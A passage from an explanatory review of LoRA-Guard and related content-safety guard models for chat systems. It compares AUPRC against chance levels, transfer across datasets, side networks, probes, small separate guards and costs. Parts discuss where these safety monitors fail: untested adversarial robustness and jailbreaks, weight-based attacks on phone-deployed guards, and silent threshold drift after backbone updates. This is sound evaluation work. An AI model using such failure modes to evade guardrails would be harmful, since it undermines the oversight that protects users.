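All five guards should have been tested on the same texts with the same labels, so the last column should be constant. The inputs are rounded, and the LoRA-Guard figures are medians that may come from different runs, but neither seems enough to explain a gap this large. The same calculation gives about 0.58 for all three LoRA-Guard models on BeaverTails, where the known share is 0.57, and 0.07 to 0.08 on ToxicChat, where the known share is 0.07.

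The missing labels are a likely explanation. The LoRA-Guard rows fit the July rule, which counts the unclear texts as harmful, and the Llama Guard rows fit the December rule, which leaves them out. Elesedy and colleagues may have accidentally scored the two groups under different rules. Only their code or raw scores could confirm this.

If so, the AUPRC scores are not comparable, because guessing would score about 0.82 in the LoRA-Guard rows and about 0.61 in the Llama Guard rows. LoRA-Guard would be only about a fifth of the way from guessing to a perfect score, compared with about 70% for Llama Guard 3-1B and about 85% for Llama Guard 3-8B.

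The LoRA-Guard models flagged 51% to 56% of harmful texts (recall) and 47% to 52% of safe ones (the false positive rate), which is close to random guessing. Recall may be unfairly low if many of the "harmful" texts are really unclear cases. The false positive rate does not have this problem, because a text counts as safe under either rule only if it has a negative label in every category.

Elesedy and colleagues suggest that the false positives come from BeaverTails' low threshold for harm. But a guard with a low threshold should also catch more harmful texts, and LoRA-Guard's recall was well below Llama Guard 3's. The input format may be a better explanation, since the OpenAI texts have no reply and the December guards' training data included no such texts. The OpenAI test is also the only December test that resembles checking a user's prompt before the chat model answers. Training on prompts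 alone might fix the problem, but the results don't show that the published guards can check prompts alone.

In the July version, Elesedy and colleagues were more optimistic about the same dataset, concluding that guards trained on ToxicChat seem to generalise to the OpenAI set "with marginal loss in performance". Those guards had an AUPRC of 0.79 to 0.81 on it, close to the 0.82 to 0.83 of guards trained on the OpenAI set itself.

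But the chance level for AUPRC was about 0.76, the share of harmful texts in the test portion. One group of July guards flagged practically every text, with a median recall of 1.00, so its precision of 0.76 was about equal to that share. The ToxicChat guard for TinyLlama also had a precision of 0.76, so the texts it flagged were no more likely to be harmful than texts picked at random. The small drop in AUPRC shows only that neither set of guards did much better than guessing under these labels.

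Even Llama Guard had an AUPRC of 0.82 in this July test. Inan and colleagues measured 0.847 for it on the whole dataset. If they counted missing labels as safe, a random classifier would have scored only 0.31. The July labelling rule gives good and bad guards similar scores, which also explains why the adapters seemed to add nothing.

### Transfer to ToxicChat

Transfer is easier to judge on ToxicChat, because its labels are complete and its chance level is only 0.07. The December guards, trained on BeaverTails, did much better than chance there but much worse than guards trained on ToxicChat.

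| Guard | AUPRC | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA-Guard, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| LoRA-Guard, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| LoRA-Guard, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.70 | – |

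The best LoRA-Guard model would catch about 145 of the 362 toxic test examples and wrongly flag about 140 safe ones. In July, guards built on older chat models, with adapters of similar size, had scored 0.88 to 0.91 on the same test. The main difference is that their training data included ToxicChat examples. A larger chat model did not make up for the wrong data, as the 8B guard scored slightly below the 3B one.

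Part of the problem is that BeaverTails labels whole exchanges, while ToxicChat labels only the prompt. *WildGuard* (2024), which introduces another guard model, accordingly uses ToxicChat to test prompt classification and BeaverTails to test reply classification.

This may also have lowered Llama Guard 3's score. The original Llama Guard scored 0.63 on ToxicChat when Inan and colleagues gave it only the prompts and a description of ToxicChat's own categories. It would be surprising if its successor were only half as good. Elesedy and colleagues do not report adapting the categories for Llama Guard 3 or telling it to judge only the user. LoRA-Guard's small lead over it on ToxicChat is therefore weak evidence that LoRA-Guard transfers better.

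The July guards trained on the OpenAI set scored 0.19 to 0.39 on ToxicChat. Elesedy and colleagues saw this as a failure to transfer, whereas guards trained on ToxicChat transferred successfully to the OpenAI set. The contrast disappears or even reverses when the scores are compared with chance, because 0.39 is more than five times the chance level on ToxicChat, while 0.80 is barely above chance on the OpenAI set. The guards trained on the OpenAI set also had only 1,004 training examples. But their three Llama 3 runs differed by 0.30, so an operator could not have relied on getting a good one.

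### Attacks, phones and other languages

Elesedy and colleagues did not test LoRA-Guard against people trying to fool it. ToxicChat contains some jailbreak attempts, but the researchers report no separate score for these. In the July version, they warn against using the guards on new kinds of data because of "dataset differences and lack of robustness training". Deliberate attacks are a particular concern on a phone because an attacker can get access to the guard's weights, and some attacks use a model's weights to search for text that it will misjudge.

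They also ran none of the experiments on a phone. The LoRA-Guard scores come from data-centre GPUs.

The paper reports no results for languages other than English, although some jailbreaks rely on them. Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* supports eight languages, including Hindi and Thai. A LoRA-Guard model might inherit some ability in other languages from its chat model, but the experiments don't show how much.

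The baselines are also out of date. The OpenAI score dates from January 2024, and OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* describes a newer moderation model tested that September. NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview* describes a later Llama Guard that checks images as well as text. *ExpGuard* (2026) and *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) still use all three datasets to test newer guards.

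## What later experiments by others show

No one appears to have published a reproduction of LoRA-Guard. In the July version of the paper, Elesedy and colleagues promised to release the trained weights, but none of the later experiments described below used them or involved a product built on LoRA-Guard. Its release and deployment remain unconfirmed. But several researchers have tested guards that share some of its design choices.

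### Low-rank adapters against full fine-tuning

The comparisons with Llama Guard cannot show whether using LoRA reduces a guard's accuracy. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, point out that the fully fine-tuned guards in the LoRA-Guard experiments had different base models and training data. This criticism applies well to the December comparison with Llama Guard 3, but less well to one July baseline, a Llama Guard fine-tuned on ToxicChat, although Meta had already done its own safety training on that model.

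Alderete and colleagues, most of them at the company Fiddler AI, ran a more controlled comparison of two 400-million-parameter models pretrained on the same data. One is an encoder, in which every token can draw on the tokens before and after it. The other is a decoder, which reads from left to right as chat models do. They trained both to label prompts from NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0 dataset as safe or unsafe, and repeated most setups with 15 random seeds. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a guard's accuracy on safe prompts and on unsafe ones, so guessing scores 50%.

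When Alderete and colleagues used learning rates from earlier work, full fine-tuning beat LoRA by two to three points, with scores of 84.6% and 82.6% on the encoder. They then tried six learning rates for each method on the encoder. At the best rates, LoRA scored 84.4% and full fine-tuning 84.1%, which met the equivalence standard they had set in advance. LoRA trained about one fiftieth as many weights.

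LoRA was also much more sensitive to the learning rate. At five times the usual rate, its validation accuracy fell to 68%, compared with 83% for full fine-tuning. This makes it more plausible that the failed rank-128 runs in the July version needed a lower learning rate. Alderete and colleagues did not repeat the full search on the decoder, the kind of model LoRA-Guard uses. In one decoder setup, LoRA trailed full fine-tuning by 2.7 points, and halving its learning rate recovered 1.7 of them.

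The decoder scored about the same whether its verdict came from a new classification head or was generated as a word. With LoRA, the scores were 78.0% and 78.7%, a gap well within the variation between runs. LoRA-Guard's head therefore probably doesn't reduce accuracy, and with it the guard doesn't need to generate text.

Training the decoder to write a one-sentence reason after its verdict helped more. LoRA's score rose to 82.7%, level with full fine-tuning, although some of the gain may reflect a poor learning rate for the guard trained without reasons. The reason comes after the verdict and cannot influence it, so the benefit comes from training, and a deployed guard could stop before writing the reason. When Alderete and colleagues replaced the reasons with a single fixed sentence of similar length, the gain disappeared. LoRA-Guard as published could not use this method because its guarding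 path has no text output.

LoRA may have another advantage when an operator keeps retraining a guard against new attacks. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports a median defence success rate of 100% across ten attacks with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. But the median F1 on the kinds of prompts the guard already knew was 85% with LoRA and 80% with full fine-tuning.

### Side networks that need no second pass

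LoRA-Guard's adapters change the chat model's features, so the guard needs a second pass over the text. In *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested whether a guard can do as well with the features the chat model already computes.

Apple researchers' best design uses a side network, a small transformer that runs next to the chat model. Its feature vectors are one sixteenth as long as the chat model's, and it has half as many attention heads. Each side-network layer takes in the output of a chat-model layer, shrunk to fit, and the output of the previous side-network layer. The last layer produces the harm score. Information flows only from the chat model to the side network, so the chat model's replies and KV cache stay the same, and the guard can run while the chat model writes.

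For a 7-billion-parameter chat model, the side network has roughly 25 million weights and adds 0.8% to the arithmetic for a 500-token text. Measured running time rose by about 5%, though the code was not optimised for speed. The side network takes more computation to train than LoRA adapters because it has to learn to imitate the chat model before it learns to detect harm. That first stage took one and a half to two days on eight data-centre GPUs.

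Krishna and colleagues compared it with three other ways of using the same chat model. The table shows their AUC scores on BeaverTails-30k.

| Chat model | Prompted chat model | Linear probe | Side network | LoRA guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

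A linear probe is a linear classifier that takes the chat model's unchanged features as input, much like LoRA-Guard's head without the adapters. It adds almost no computation, whereas the LoRA guard adds 100%.

This LoRA guard has rank-32 adapters, as the December LoRA-Guard models do, but no guard head. Instead, it is prompted to say whether the reply contains harmful content, and it answers "Yes" or "No". Its score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of both words. This difference is probably minor, since the output format mattered little in the experiments by Alderete and colleagues.

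The scores cannot be compared with LoRA-Guard's AUPRC of 0.94 to 0.95 on the same dataset, because AUC normally means the area under a different curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. Random guessing therefore gives an AUC of 0.5 on any dataset, but an AUPRC of about 0.57 on this one. In the earlier example with ten texts, both measures happen to be 0.83. If that test set contained ten copies of each safe text, AUC would still be 0.83, but AUPRC would fall to 0.59.

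Comparisons within the table are safer. The side network scores slightly higher than the LoRA guard on the Qwen models and slightly lower on the other two. Gaps of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little, because Krishna and colleagues report one training run for each Qwen guard and the best of three for the others. So on BeaverTails, the second pass seems to give almost no advantage over a side network.

The probes did nearly as well on Qwen but fell behind on Mistral and Gemma. They did worse still at detecting summaries that contradict their source, with an AUC of 0.62 to 0.83, compared with 0.88 to 0.90 for side networks and 0.88 to 0.93 for LoRA. An operator considering probes to save resources would have to test them on the intended chat model and task. Krishna and colleagues trained and tested each guard on the same dataset, so it is also unclear how well side networks handle unfamiliar data.

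The first column helps explain why LLM Self Defense failed in the December experiments. Asking the chat model to judge the exchange was little better than guessing with Qwen2.5-7B but worked fairly well with Gemma2-9B, so how well self-checking works seems to depend heavily on the model. Krishna and colleagues put their question after the conversation, so this method can also reuse the KV cache.

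### Training data and unfamiliar prompts

LoRA-Guard did well on ToxicChat only when its training data included ToxicChat examples. A more recent guard, LR-Guard, has the same problem to a lesser degree. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes how LR-Guard adds LoRA adapters to a frozen Llama 3.1 8B, the same chat model as the largest December LoRA-Guard. LR-Guard labels only prompts, and the paper does not propose using the frozen model for chat as well.

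LR-Guard places 32 trainable tokens after the prompt. Eight represent the argument that the prompt is safe, eight the argument that it is unsafe, and sixteen the weighing of the two. The model is trained to match its internal states at these tokens to those of a teacher model that writes out all three steps. LR-Guard can then process the 32 tokens in one pass and give its verdict without writing out the reasoning. If someone wants to inspect a decision, a second LoRA adapter reuses the guard's KV cache to turn the internal states into a written argument.

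LR-Guard had an F1 of 0.84 on ToxicChat when it was trained on that dataset. When Islam and colleagues trained it instead on Aegis 2.0 and on WildGuardMix, another collection of labelled prompts, its F1 on ToxicChat fell to 0.70 and 0.69 respectively. Nearly all of the loss came from false alarms. In the run for which they give details, recall was at least 0.85 with each of the three training sets, but precision dropped from 0.83 with ToxicChat to 0.60 with Aegis 2.0 and 0.57 with WildGuardMix. The false positive rate rose from 1.4% to 4.4% and 5.3% respectively.

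The July LoRA-Guard for Llama 3 8B had an F1 of 0.83 after training on ToxicChat, so LR-Guard's additions make little visible difference there. The results without ToxicChat training are more informative. The December LoRA-Guard for Llama 3.1 8B, trained on BeaverTails, had an F1 of only 0.39, calculated from its precision and recall. Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix label prompts separately, which BeaverTails does not. LR-Guard's much smaller drop supports the suspicion that BeaverTails prepares a model poorly for judging prompts, although the two training methods also differ.

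LR-Guard took longer when it wrote more. On a data-centre GPU, it took 70 milliseconds to give a one-word verdict on a single prompt, and 505 milliseconds when it added a formatted answer listing the offending phrases. The teacher, which writes out its reasoning first, took more than nine seconds.

Alderete and colleagues tested their small guards on harder material, and the results were much worse than one would expect from the guards' scores on familiar data. They compared the guards with Ministral 3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter chat model that had no guard training and was prompted for a verdict. Every trained guard beat the prompted model's verdicts on Aegis 2.0 but trailed them by 8 to 23 points on WildJailbreak, a set of synthetic prompts that includes disguised harmful requests.

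The trained guards also flagged 27% to 66% of harmless prompts that only sound alarming, compared with 2% to 3% for the prompted model. Changing the threshold would not have fixed this for the guards with a classification head, because they also ranked the prompts worse. These failures occurred with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. The prompted model had some advantages, since it is about twenty times the size of the guards and may have seen the test data during pretraining.

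A LoRA guard on a larger backbone can do better. The LR-Guard trained on WildGuardMix caught 96.7% of harmful prompts in WildJailbreak, with a false positive rate of 9%, and flagged 4% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a smaller test of the same kind of false alarm. But largely the same research team made WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, so this is a milder test of unfamiliar data than it first appears. Elesedy and colleagues ran neither kind of test, and a high score on BeaverTails doesn't show how a guard would do on either.

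### When the chat model changes

When a phone maker updates its chat model, it also changes the features that a shared guard uses. If the new model has the same dimensions, the old adapters and guard head will still load and produce scores. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) shows how a guard left unchanged after such an update can fail without an obvious sign.

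Other researchers trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of safe ones. They then replaced the language model with an updated version without changing the probes or thresholds. In the worst case, an update from the base version of Mistral 7B to its chat version, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. The update had raised the scores of safe and harmful prompts together, so their order stayed almost the same but many more safe prompts crossed the threshold.

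Updates from one chat model to the next are closer to what a phone maker would do. Across nine updates, mostly of this kind, the false positive rate at least doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. The fall, which came after Mistral released a new version of its chat model, was more dangerous because the share of harmful prompts the old probe caught also dropped, from 74% to 37%. The AUC again changed by less than 0.01.

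Small updates can matter too. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B on safety data for only 25 steps, and the false positive rate at the worst-affected layer reached 21 times its target. The same amount of training on general instructions raised it to 1.6 times the target. These figures come from single training runs, but a safety patch is the kind of update a company might release quickly.

Shire and Kim tested linear probes and small neural networks, not LoRA guards. They used LoRA only to update the language model. Such an update might affect LoRA-Guard more or less strongly, but its scores also depend on the chat model's weights, so the same failure is possible. Checking the AUPRC after an update would not reliably reveal this failure.

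An operator can easily correct a shifted threshold by running a stored set of safe prompts through the updated model and picking the threshold that again flags 1% of them. With 1,000 stored prompts, this brought the average false positive rate back to within 2% of its target in all nine cases where Shire and Kim report the test. The method needs no new labels, but it does not restore any ability to detect harm that the guard has lost. A separate guard, which does not share the chat model's weights, avoids the problem.

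### Small separate guards

Separate guards have also become smaller since Elesedy and colleagues designed LoRA-Guard. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) introduces LeanGuard, an encoder with 395 million weights. It reads up to 512 tokens in one pass and uses three linear heads to judge whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. Its average F1 across these tasks is 82.9%, compared with 82.1% for GuardReasoner-1B, a larger guard that writes out its reasoning.

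*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a guard from Astroware AI with 0.8 billion weights. The guard checks only replies and scores harm after every token, so an app can stop a reply partway through. Its average F1 on six tests is 83.6%, or 83.3% when the researchers chose the decision rule on separate data. Qwen3Guard models with four and eight billion weights also average 83.6%.

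The table compares the cost of adding each guard to a chat model with 7 or 8 billion weights.

| Guard | Weights added | Memory at 16 bits | Operations for 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA-Guard | 13.7 million | 27 MB | 8 trillion |
| Side network | about 25 million | about 50 MB | 0.06 trillion |
| LeanGuard | 395 million | 0.8 GB | 0.4 trillion |
| HaloGuard 2.0 | 0.8 billion | 1.6 GB | 0.8 trillion |

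Na describes LeanGuard as using about 100 times less compute than a reasoning guard. That figure does not apply to LoRA-Guard, which, like LeanGuard, gives its verdict in one pass. By the arithmetic in the table, LeanGuard uses about 20 times less compute than LoRA-Guard on an 8-billion-parameter chat model and about three times less on a 1-billion-parameter one.

Scores on BeaverTails are roughly comparable because the experiments appear to use the same 3,021 test pairs. LoRA-Guard's F1 was 0.86 to 0.88. Lenin and colleagues list 0.86 for the smallest Qwen3Guard, which has 0.6 billion weights, and their results imply 0.83 for HaloGuard 2.0. LoRA-Guard had the advantage of training on BeaverTails, so its small lead may not carry over to other data.

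The small guards have weaknesses too. With a threshold that flags 1% of safe texts, LeanGuard catches only 44.8% of harmful ones. At that threshold, about six in ten of its flags would be correct on traffic that is 3.4% harmful. HaloGuard 2.0 misses 30% of the harmful replies in WildGuardTest, one of its six tests.

An early version of HaloGuard 2.0 also relied too much on the prompt. When given a safe and a harmful reply to the same prompt, it labelled both correctly in only 14% of cases. Lenin and colleagues trained a copy on 106,043 further replies, built around matched pairs, and averaged its weights with the original's. The average F1 rose from 72.8% to 83.6%. LoRA-Guard could have a similar weakness, although BeaverTails contains several replies to each prompt. Elesedy and colleagues report no test with matched pairs.

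HaloGuard 2.0 takes 0.37 milliseconds per token for each conversation when a data-centre GPU checks 64 conversations at once. The same GPU takes 22 milliseconds per token when it checks only one, as a phone would, mostly because of the overhead of starting each step. Na provides LeanGuard in a format meant for devices but reports no timings from a phone. LeanGuard would add only 5% to the memory of a 16-gigabyte chat model. With a 1-billion-parameter chat model compressed to 0.6 gigabytes, it would more than double the total memory unless the developer also compressed the guard.
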